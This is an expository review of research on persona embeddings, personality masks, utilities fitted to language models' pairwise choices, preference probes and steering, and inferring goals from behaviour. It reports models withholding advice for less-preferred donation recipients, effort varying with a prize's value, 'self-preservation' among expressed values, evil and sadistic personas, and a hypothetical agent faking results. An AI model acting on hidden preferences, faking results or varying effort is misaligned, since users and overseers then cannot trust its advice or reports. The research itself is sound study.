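Earlier methods also represented people as vectors, called persona embeddings. USER-LLM encodes a person's history of interactions. Persona-Plug combines a person's past texts according to their relevance to the current question, so the vector changes with each question. DEP records how a person differs from similar people. All three methods compute the vector with an encoder network and were designed mainly to predict preferences or do tasks well. Cho and Cheong asked instead whether such a vector can convey personality.

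Their training data came from people who had disclosed personality test results or types. One dataset covered 8,608 forum users and their types on the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people by four pairs of opposites: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Two others, Essays and PANDORA, had Big Five scores for 2,081 and 1,178 people. The training used only what these people wrote, not their types or scores.

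A small network turns each code z into a soft prefix, a set of 24 vectors placed before the prompt. The prefix works like a system prompt that doesn't correspond to any words. The codes are free parameters, so training adjusts them directly, as it does weights. An encoder would have limited them to values it could compute, and in early tests a learned encoder did no better than principal components of the same inputs.

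The training loss has four terms:

L = L(reconstruction) + L(margin) + L(encoder) + 0.01‖z‖²

The reconstruction term rewards codes that make the model, Qwen 2.5-3B, assign a high probability to the person's own posts. By itself, it has an easy solution: the network could produce one prefix that suits forum posts in general and ignore the codes. The margin term prevents this by requiring a person's own code to explain their text better than someone else's:

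L(margin) = max(0, 0.15 + loss with own code − loss with other code)

If the prediction loss is 2.50 with the right code and 2.55 with the wrong one, the penalty is 0.10. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches 0.15. The last term keeps the codes small, because codes that drift too far produce poor text.

The encoder term trains an encoder to predict each person's code from up to 32 posts. The encoder can then predict a code for new people, who have no trained one. A further 60 training steps on a new person's posts can refine the prediction. This takes about 30 seconds and changes the code a great deal, as the refined code has a cosine similarity of 0.635 with the prediction.

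### Where the codes work and where they do not

Cho and Cheong tested the codes on 360 new people, 120 from each dataset. Qwen answered everyday questions and interview questions under each person's code. A scorer trained on real people's posts then estimated personality from the answers, and the researchers compared its estimates with the person's own label. The interview results were as follows:

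| How the model learns about the person | MBTI (AUROC) | Essays (AUROC) | PANDORA (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined code | 0.782 | 0.588 | 0.164 |
| Encoder's code | 0.729 | 0.573 | 0.143 |
| Persona-Plug | 0.632 | 0.589 | 0.208 |
| DEP | 0.643 | 0.595 | 0.156 |
| Traits stated in a prompt | 0.655 | 0.526 | 0.079 |
| Five of the person's posts in the prompt | 0.656 | 0.567 | 0.104 |
| Another person's code | 0.468 | 0.513 | 0.034 |
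| Nothing | 0.556 | 0.487 | −0.006 |

The refined codes clearly outperform the other methods on MBTI, and using another person's code removes the effect. They have no such lead on the two Big Five datasets, where every method is weak. With 120 people, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.09, so the ranking of the refined codes and Persona-Plug on PANDORA could easily reverse.

The MBTI scores might partly reflect copied style, because the same style-sensitive network processed the posts for both the encoder and the scorer. Cho and Cheong therefore repeated the scoring with two other networks. The refined codes still scored highest, at 0.686 and 0.790 on the interviews. But with the stricter network, the encoder's unrefined codes scored 0.611, below DEP (0.632) and posts in the prompt (0.645). The advantage therefore depends on refinement, and neither rival embedding had an equivalent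 step. Refining the rival embeddings too would show whether free codes are better or whether any vector benefits from extra training on the person's posts.

Vocabulary could explain part of the contrast between datasets. People who display an MBTI type on a forum may often discuss personality types, and a code that makes the answers discuss them too would raise the scores. Cho and Cheong acknowledge that the scorers may respond to topic or vocabulary. They also note that the labels are self-reported and that MBTI has weaker scientific support than the Big Five.

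The codes partly transfer to another model. Cho and Cheong kept the codes learned with Qwen and trained only a new prefix network for Llama 3.1 8B. The average MBTI score was 0.592 with the right person's code and 0.492 with someone else's. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.198, so the effect could be very small. Extraversion did not transfer, since its score was 0.529 with the right code and 0.580 with the wrong one.

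### Codes that work without names

Cho and Cheong trained the codes without labels, then tested whether they contained the four MBTI axes. Linear probes recovered all four from the codes of new people, with an AUROC of 0.741 for thinking–feeling, 0.687 for extraversion–introversion, 0.647 for judging–perceiving and 0.644 for sensing–intuition. However, none of the ten leading principal components correlated significantly with any axis, so these familiar traits are not the main ways in which the codes differ.

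The significance test is puzzling, however. The strongest of the 40 correlations, between the second component and thinking–feeling, was 0.393. With 120 people, its p-value would be about 0.00001, well below the 0.00125 needed to pass the correction for multiple tests. Either this analysis used far fewer people or it contains a mistake. The correlation also isn't negligible. If the two groups were equal in size and their scores followed bell curves, the component alone would separate them with an AUROC of about 0.73, nearly matching the probe.

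A weaker version of the finding still holds. No axis accounts for more than about 15% of the variance in any of the ten components, so each component mostly reflects something else, plausibly subject matter, vocabulary or writing style. Frising and Balcells found a similar mismatch in Llama's activations.

Individual numbers in a code have no fixed meaning either. Rotating all the codes together and adjusting the prefix network and encoder to compensate would leave the training loss unchanged. Factors in factor analysis can be rotated in the same way. Principal component analysis picks out particular axes, but it ranks them by how much the codes vary along each one. That ranking may not match how much each axis changes the text, because the prefix network can amplify a small difference between codes or ignore a large one.

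Conditioning can therefore work without giving users a control they understand. A user can ask for a particular person's code without knowing what the individual numbers in it mean. PsychAdapter, which Vu and colleagues built for Llama and Gemma models, instead takes Big Five scores as input. Users know what they are setting, but the model cannot distinguish between two people with the same scores.

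The probes suggest a compromise, because each gives a named direction within the code. A user could start from one person's code and move it towards "feeling" while leaving the rest mostly unchanged, though Cho and Cheong did not test this. The four directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.105, which they take as a sign that the traits are largely independent. But random directions in 128 dimensions would average about 0.07, so the angles are weak evidence that changing one trait would leave the others unchanged.

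### Masks that select part of a network

A third approach removes weights instead of adding anything. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, ran small sets of text typical of a persona through a model and scored each weight by

importance = |w| × a

where w is the weight and a is the average size of the activation it multiplies. A weight of −3 with an average activation of 0.2 scores 0.6, and a weight of 1 with an average activation of 2 scores 2, so the method would keep the second one first. For each output of a layer, it keeps the highest-scoring weights and sets the rest to zero. Switching personas then means switching masks, and nothing needs training. For opposite personas, a contrastive version favours weights whose activations differ most between the two sets of text.

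With the best masks, which removed 60% of the weights in each layer, Llama 2 13B showed the intended MBTI type 75% of the time. With another scoring method, the success rate fell from 69% to 44% as the share of weights removed rose from 40% to 60%. On a two-choice test of power-seeking, the best mask scored 56.5%, not far above the 50% expected from random choice. A prompt scored 41.0% and fine-tuning scored 64.0%.

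The model separated some MBTI axes more clearly than others. Masks for introversion and extraversion differed in 1.34% of positions on average, and masks for thinking and feeling in 1.08%. Masks differed in only about 0.75% of positions for sensing–intuition and for judging–perceiving, and the model often confused types that differed on those axes. Cho and Cheong's probes also did best on thinking–feeling and extraversion–introversion. This agreement suggests that some MBTI distinctions show more clearly in text than others, although both studies rely on type labels from people or datasets.

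Ye and colleagues tested whether particular weights cause the persona. Unmasked Llama 3 8B tested as an extraverted, "judging" type, so they applied a mask for INFP, which is introverted and "perceiving", and then restored one component at a time. Restoring an early attention component changed little. Restoring one part of the fourth layer changed the judging–perceiving result from 15–4 in favour of perceiving to 13–6 in favour of judging. The masked weights there affect the answers, but this does not show that they form a circuit for personality, because restoring a large block of general-purpose weights could shift the answers back towards the original model whatever the mask was for. Repeating the test with masks of the same size made from unrelated text would show whether that explains the result.

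*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that removing so many weights may also do damage that simple tests miss. The masks lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by at most 1.6 points. But the unmasked model scored only 37.8% in this set-up, and guessing would give 25%, so the test had little room to detect a loss.

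## From a model's choices to its values

An adapter or a mask can change how a model behaves without showing which outcomes the model treats as better or worse. To study values more directly, researchers offer a model two options at a time, record what it picks, and look for numbers that would explain its choices. Economists call these numbers utilities. A utility is also a latent variable, since it isn't observed directly, but it places outcomes on a scale rather than models or conversations.

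### How pairwise choices become utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which state of the world they would prefer. A model had to answer "A" or "B". Because a model may answer differently when asked again, the researchers let the utility of each outcome vary around an average. In their Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

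P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Suppose the means of two outcomes are one unit apart and each has a variance of 1. The fraction is 1 / √2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76. The model should therefore pick the outcome with the higher mean about 76% of the time. If the means were equal, it would pick each outcome half the time.

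In practice the analyst starts with the choices and searches for the means and variances that make them most probable. The choices may not fit any set of utilities well, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs and the Thurstonian model has only 1,000 numbers to fit them with, a mean and a variance for each outcome. For example, if x beats y 76% of the time, y beats z 76% of the time, and all the variances are 1, then the means of x and z are two units apart and x should beat z 92% of the time. A language model that chose z over x most of the time would not fit these utilities.

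Only relative differences between utilities are meaningful. Adding 5 to every mean leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every mean and standard deviation. A utility of 2 in one model therefore can't be compared directly with a utility of 2 in another.

### Coherent choices in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. They generally asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders. As models became more capable, the fitted utilities predicted their choices on new pairs more accurately, and preference cycles became rarer. In a preference cycle, a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. These cycles fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

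Part of this decline may reflect more decisive choices rather than a more consistent ranking. In the example above, x, y and z have a perfectly consistent order, but sampling each choice at its predicted rate would still produce a cycle about 10% of the time. The improved fit on new pairs is better evidence of coherence.

The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore predict some answers outside the two-option format, though those answers are still about imaginary situations.

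The most widely alarming results concern exchange rates between lives. For each country, the researchers fitted the utility of saving N people as

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

and then found the numbers of people in two countries that would have equal utility. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

These rates depend on how much a model responds to the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂) / a. A gap of 2.3 between the b values gives a rate of about 10 when a is 1, and about 100 when a is 0.5. A large rate could therefore mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that it has a mild preference and responds only weakly to the number of lives.

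Later studies have mostly confirmed that models' choices are coherent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven newer models and predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made the choices less hypothetical by having 20 models choose between tasks and then perform them. More capable models again had stronger and more coherent preferences. They tended to favour technical jobs over real estate, and explaining concepts over giving relationship advice.

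However, a coherent ranking reflects a model's values only if it also guides the model when nobody has asked for a ranking. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rank possible recipients of donations by preference, and separately to rank them alphabetically. The models were nearly perfect at the alphabetical ranking, but this doesn't show that they value names beginning with A.

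### Order, wording and framing

A common objection is that forced choices depend as much on how the question is posed as on what the model prefers. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, for example, it picked whichever was labelled option A. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. With $10,000 on offer, GPT-4o chose the money in either order, and with $1,000, it chose the car. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference, and this made the utilities fit better across many models.

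This is a good reason to average, but the evidence doesn't show that models have learned a strategy for expressing indifference. A fixed bias towards A would produce the same pattern, because it would determine the answer only when the preference was weak. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the researchers work, still asks every pair in both orders for its 2026 dashboard of values in newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

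To test the effects of wording and framing, Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with differently phrased instructions, and with option labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed questions after long software-engineering logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, utilities correlated highly across these versions.

A high overall correlation is easier to achieve when the outcomes differ greatly. The 500 outcomes include an asteroid devastating the Earth and a gift of $10, and any sensible rewording should keep their utilities far apart. The same rewording could still reverse many closer comparisons, which matter more for exchange rates. Reporting stability separately for pairs with similar utilities would show whether this happens.

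Later tests have found less stability. An undated set of slides from MINT Lab describes a test that compares increasingly good outcomes with one fixed alternative. A coherent model should choose the outcome more often as it improves. At two steps in the series, GLM-4.5 Hybrid instead became less likely to choose human happiness over saving one alligator. Across models, rankings followed the expected order only 59.5% of the time on average, and turning on reasoning generally helped.

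Some of these failures could be sampling noise. Each step in the alligator example had 20 trials. If a model's true rate were 50% at two neighbouring steps, the observed rate would fall from the first to the second about 44% of the time. Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*. They conclude that models' value rankings are not stable. Scenarios were the strongest of the persuasion methods they studied.

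If a conversation can change which character a model is playing, it may also change what the model appears to value. Utilities measured with short, neutral questions would then describe the Assistant at the start of a conversation, and other personas might have different utilities. Averaging over option orders can't solve this second problem.

### A preference vector in two models

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* investigates what happens inside a model when its preferences change. Oscar Gilg and colleagues assembled 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They presented the tasks in pairs to Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, and each model chose which task in each pair to complete. They then converted these choices to utilities using Mazeika and colleagues' method.

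They then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the activation at the end of the user's message. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. They used 4,000 tasks to train the probe, 1,000 to adjust a setting that limits overfitting, and 1,000 to test the probe.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities, new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
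| Correlation with utilities, new topics | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Largest change in choice rate from steering | About 98 points | About 6 points at similar strengths |

For the second row, the researchers trained the probe on 13 topics and tested it on the fourteenth, repeating this for every topic. The result makes it less likely that the probe had only memorised which topics Gemma prefers, such as fiction.

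The probe could still be detecting a task's content instead of the model's evaluation of it. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that summarises what a text is about. This second probe predicted utilities less accurately than the probes on the models' own activations, and the gap widened on new topics.

A stricter test keeps the task the same and changes the preference. The researchers wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt and changed only the sentence about one interest, making the character either fascinated or bored by it. The task matching that interest had the largest change in probe score of all 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. A fixed judgement of the task could not produce this result, but the probe may partly detect a match between an interest and a task, since the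 words of the biography also changed.

### The sign change under an evil persona

One test compared Gemma's Assistant persona with an evil persona who enjoys cruelty. The researchers paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same subjects and added a response carrying out each task to the conversation. When they applied the vector to Gemma's activations, the harmful versions scored on average 4.52 lower than the harmless ones under the Assistant persona, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. This reversal is what one would expect if the vector represents what the current character prefers.

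The text encoder processed the same conversations, including the evil prompt. Its difference moved from −3.23 to −1.01, so it still ranked harmless tasks higher. But its shift of 2.22 is about two fifths of the probe's shift of 5.67, which suggests that descriptive features of the conversation account for some of the effect. The probe's difference changed sign only in Gemma, and only at the end of the response. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, it shrank towards zero.

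### Steering choices with the vector

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. Gemma chose the former about 1% of the time at the strongest negative setting and about 99% of the time at the strongest positive setting. Random directions of the same length had no effect. The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that choice.

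The vector gives strong control over Gemma's choices, but Gemma may not normally rely on it. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, Gemma made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. Other directions presumably carry enough information to replace it. Removing random directions changed more choices, up to about a quarter of them. This is hard to explain, because a random direction should hold only about 1/5,376 of the squared length of one of Gemma's activations, so the test with random directions is worth repeating.

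The probe was more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering hardly worked in Qwen. The pilot test used only ten pairs, though increasing the steering strength fortyfold did not help. Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which might make it harder to steer with a single vector.

### One representation, different preferences

Gilg and colleagues next asked whether different personas use the same preference vector. They gave Gemma six personas besides the Assistant, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character, and measured each one's utilities separately. They then applied the probe trained on the Assistant to activations from the other personas.

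Suppose one number in Gemma's activations represents how good a task is by the current character's standards. For tutoring a child, it might be +2 under the Assistant and −2 under the evil persona. A probe that reads this number would predict both characters' preferences correctly, while a probe that had learned only that the Assistant likes tutoring would predict +2 for both.

The actual results fall between these cases. The predictions of a probe trained on the Assistant correlated at +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities, accounting for only about 6% of the variance. But a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should have shown a slightly negative correlation, because the two personas' utilities correlated at −0.146. In all 42 combinations of training on one persona and testing on another, the probe did better than the similarity of the two personas' preferences would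 suggest.

Steering also transferred between personas. The Assistant's vector raised the six personas' average rate of choosing the steered task from about 5% to 95%. The researchers could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, so the vector does more than increase obedience to the persona prompt. When they asked open questions, steering in the positive direction made the evil persona's answers more evil, but the Assistant's answers stayed at the bottom of the evilness scale.

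These results suggest that different characters partly share a representation of preference but can use it to rank tasks differently. A fixed set of values shared by all the characters would not explain why the vector's ranking reverses under the evil persona. The researchers also found no sign that the Assistant's values lie beneath every other character. After they accounted for the personas used in training and testing, the probes' remaining errors resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's. This fits the persona selection model, in which a chatbot's preferences belong mainly to the character it is playing.

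The representation is only partly shared between personas, though. When neither persona was the Assistant, predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's preferences but at only 0.43 with the test persona's. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation for new personas from 0.49 to 0.71. An earlier abstract described the representation as "largely shared", but the later version of the paper claims only that some preference information transfers.

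Results for personas trained into the weights are mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Assistant's probe beat the similarity baseline for all 11 characters built with Maiya and colleagues' adapters. But transfer was close to zero in both directions between Qwen's Assistant and a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be sadistic. A preference probe trained on the Assistant could therefore fail on a model whose values had changed through training, the case safety researchers would most want it to detect.

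### Whether values correlate as they do in people

Even if each persona has its own values, those values might be related to each other as a person's are. In Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, 19 values form a circle. People who prioritise one value tend to prioritise its neighbours too, and to give less priority to the values on the opposite side. For example, someone who values independence tends to value novelty more and conformity less.

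Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models a 57-item questionnaire based on this theory. Each model answered it 300 times under each of five kinds of prompt, and the researchers compared the correlations between values with those found in data from 53,472 people. Standard prompts did not reproduce the human correlations. A "value anchor" prompt, which told the model to answer as a person who puts a certain value first, produced correlations much closer to them.

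Repeating one prompt may produce mostly noise, as in Peereboom and colleagues' study, so the failure under the basic prompt doesn't show that the Assistant's values conflict with one another. The anchors create respondents that differ. Telling a model to care about obeying rules will raise its scores for rule-following, but the prompt doesn't specify how its scores for novelty or kindness should change. As with personality traits, the human-like pattern therefore shows what models have learned about people, not which values guide a model in ordinary use.

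### Values in conversations

Researchers can avoid relying on theories of human values by starting with what models write to users. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) lists 3,302 values that Claude expressed in real conversations, including "copyright respect", "dramatic craft" and "self-preservation". Such a list shows which values appear in a model's replies, but the replies also depend on what users ask. A model that mostly helps with business emails will often express professionalism, even if it would put another value first when the two conflict.

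Conflicts are more informative because a model has to give something up. They also arise when two principles in a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave, lead to different replies. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested models with 43,960 questions, each designed to involve two values from the list. In one question, which involved "legal justice" and "experience sharing", a volunteer on a cold case asks how investigators recover deleted files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance, and an automated grader gave its reply 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing.

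Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, treated every question as a contest between its two values. They gave each value a strength θ with the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Thurstonian one:

P(value 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂))

The statistical model also includes a term for questions worded to favour one side. GPT-4.1-mini had a θ of 1.71 for dramatic craft and −0.02 for narrative restraint, a gap of 1.73, so it should choose dramatic craft about 85% of the time when the wording is unbiased. Grok-4 had a gap of 7.10, so it should choose dramatic craft almost every time.

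The rankings predicted the winners of new contests with 88.1% accuracy for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o and 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would give 50%. Some models may not have a consistent order of priorities across situations. The data are also sparse, since the 43,960 questions give only about 27 contests per value on average and cover less than 1% of the possible pairs. Grouping similar values might improve the predictions.

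Hua and colleagues also checked whether the rankings held in longer conversations. An auditing agent talked to each of four models and scored how strongly the model expressed two competing values. For 20 pairs of values, the favoured value got the higher score more often than chance would predict, though less reliably in GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers had picked models with predictable rankings, or with large enough gaps between values to test, so the result probably doesn't extend to every value on the list. In a separate experiment, rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values generally didn't change whether it complied.

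### Weighing several values at once

A ranking shows which value usually takes priority, but many replies balance several values. Cognitive models from psychology describe such compromises by giving each value a weight. For example, suppose a friend asks about a disappointing cake. A blunt answer scores 1 for information and 0 for kindness, while a tactful one scores 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on kindness, the blunt answer scores 0.80 overall and the tactful answer 0.64. With equal weights, they score 0.50 and 0.70. An analyst who observes many answers can infer the weights.

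Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply this approach in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. Unlike a simple ranking, it can represent a language model as honest and kind to different degrees in the same sentence. However, the weights depend on which values the analyst includes. If a language model avoids blunt answers because they are short, but the cognitive model includes only information and kindness, this would be wrongly counted as kindness.

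The weights may also change between settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares weights estimated from one-off preference tests with those estimated from strategic games. One weight was high for every model in the tests but substantially lower in the games. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both.

### Whether preferences predict later behaviour

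If measured preferences are values in a practical sense, they should affect what a model does in separate tasks. Slama and colleagues tested this in five models, using 72 possible recipients of donations. The models' preferences were consistent, with rankings from pairwise choices and from direct lists correlating at 0.91 to 0.92. The models then advised users on where to donate. Their advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98 in pairwise choices and at 0.80 to 0.91 when they divided up $100,000. They also more often refused to advise when a less-preferred recipient was involved.

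These correlations matter to users, who may receive advice shaped by preferences they don't know about. But the advice question closely resembles the preference question. A model that judged one recipient more worthy would give the same answer to both, even if it weren't motivated to help that recipient in any other way.

A better test is whether a model works harder for a cause it prefers. Slama and colleagues told models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest positive correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5% between the least and most preferred recipients. The researchers found no effect on web research and cybersecurity tasks, but had too few trials to detect a small one.

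Extra effort can do little to improve reading comprehension that is already good, so Zhou and Ackerman used writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts. They told each model that, if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a specific outcome. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. LLM judges who did not see the outcome compared the writing done for a high-ranked outcome with the writing done for a low-ranked one.

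| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the expected side |
|---|---|
| A high-utility prize instead of a low-utility one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the writer | 61.2% |
| No prize instead of a harmful one | 59.5% |

The interval for the first row was 48.7% to 53.6%, so the test would probably have detected a moderate effect. The second row shows that models could have written better and that the judges would have noticed. Models wrote no better when the prize was saving 1,000 lives than when there was no prize. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences do not act as incentives.

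That conclusion fits most of the evidence, but models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, which suggests that how a model values an outcome can sometimes affect its work. Three of the four groups of prizes were about saving people or animals, so even a low-ranked prize was usually good. Models may distinguish good causes from harmful ones when they work but ignore the finer rankings that forced choices reveal. Training to be helpful could also hide a preference, since a well-trained assistant should do its best for the user whichever charity benefits.

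It is still uncertain whether models' preferences affect their behaviour in longer tasks. Slama and colleagues did not find an effect, but *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task depended on who would receive a donation. Testing the same models with the same recipients in both kinds of task, with enough runs to detect a small effect, would show whether the results differ because of the measure of effort or because of the models.

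## From a model's behaviour to its goals

Fitting utilities to choices works only if a model tends to pick what it prefers. Every attempt to infer what an agent wants from what it does relies on some assumption of this kind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that gets a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

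### One policy, many rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into two parts. Its reward function R represents what it wants, and its planner p turns those wants into a policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation:

p(R) = π

An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has two unknowns to work out. Suppose that a coding agent sometimes can't finish a task, and can then either admit this or fake a result. It always admits it. At least three different agents would do the same:

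| Planner | Reward for admitting | Reward for faking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Admits |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Admits |
| Always admits, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Admits |

The agent in the top row wants to be honest and succeeds. The one below it prefers to fake results, but is so incompetent at pursuing its goals that it always does the opposite. The agent in the last row has no goals.

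Anyone can build such a reversed agent from any other. For a planner p, define a reversed planner −p that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Giving the reversed planner the reversed reward restores the original behaviour:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The two minus signs cancel in every situation, so watching the agent in more situations doesn't help tell the two versions apart. Flipping the sign of every utility reverses the order of the preferences, whereas doubling every utility leaves it unchanged. A helper that used the wrong version would therefore work towards whatever the agent wants least.

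Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reversed agent is hardly more complicated than the ordinary explanation, although most people would dismiss it as contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reversing the agent adds only two minus signs. The agent that wants nothing is among the simplest explanations, because its program only has to reproduce the behaviour. They expect a realistic account of a person to be longer, since it would have to include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This last claim is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, and any comparison of program lengths depends on the programming language. These caveats have less force against the reversed agent, because it differs from the ordinary explanation by only two signs that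 cancel out.

Their result concerns behaviour alone, but researchers can also examine a language model's activations. They might find a quantity that the model computes for each option before picking the one that scores highest. The preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma may be such a quantity, but they obtained it by fitting a probe to Gemma's choices, a method that already assumes Gemma picks what it prefers.

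### Assumptions about competence and belief

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumptions *normative*, because no observation of behaviour can establish them. People rely on them whenever they judge that someone has made a mistake. A common one in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, on which an agent usually picks the better option but makes random errors:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(R(A) − R(B)))

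This is the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards as the strengths and an added factor β, which measures competence. If an agent picks A 73% of the time and β is 1, then A is worth 1 more than B. If β is 0.5, the gap is 2. If β is −1, A is worth 1 less than B, and the agent usually picks the option it values less. We can therefore infer which option the agent prefers if we assume that β is positive, but to infer by how much, we have to assume a value for β.

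An observer who assumes that errors are random will infer the wrong goals when the errors are systematic. If a chess player keeps falling into the same trap, the observer will gradually conclude that the player wants to lose. False beliefs can also mislead the observer. Someone who walks to a café without knowing that it closed last week will seem to want to visit an empty shop.

If observers assume that a model is competent and has accurate beliefs, they can learn a lot about its goals by changing its situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, as it would whether it wanted the coin or just wanted to go right. Moving the coin makes these two goals predict different behaviour.

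### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that experiments of this kind can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent maximises utility, sees its whole environment and generalises perfectly to new environments. They doubt that language models meet these conditions, so they combined behavioural tests with an attempt to read a model's beliefs from its activations.

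GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square on a grid, one move at a time, with the entire grid written out in its prompt. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like. Each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density had ten grids, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

The model made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, but it also collected a useless key in 17% of runs on grids with no door. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. An observer could count picking up useless keys as a mistake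 or as a sign of a second goal.

To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a small network to predict the contents of each square from the square's coordinates and the model's activations just before it began reasoning. This probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It located walls poorly, but its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. A linear probe did much worse (39% on the 11-by-11 grids, against 76% for the small network), so the map doesn't seem to be stored as simple directions in the activations.

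The researchers then checked whether each move was optimal on the true grid and on the decoded map:

| Wall density | Optimal on the true grid | Optimal on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 58% of the wrong moves made sense on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the model's moves fitted the true grid better than the decoded one (87% against 83%). On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves would look right by chance on a map with the goal slightly out of place. A comparison with randomly displaced goals would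 show how many. The fit improved when the researchers considered up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but considering more positions also makes more moves count as right.

The model's activations also held some information about its plans. A decoder predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66% of the time from activations after it, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted the first five moves in order better from activations before reasoning, getting them right 7% of the time (guessing would give 0.1%). The map became harder to decode after reasoning, so the model may be replacing a broad picture of the grid with information about its next step.

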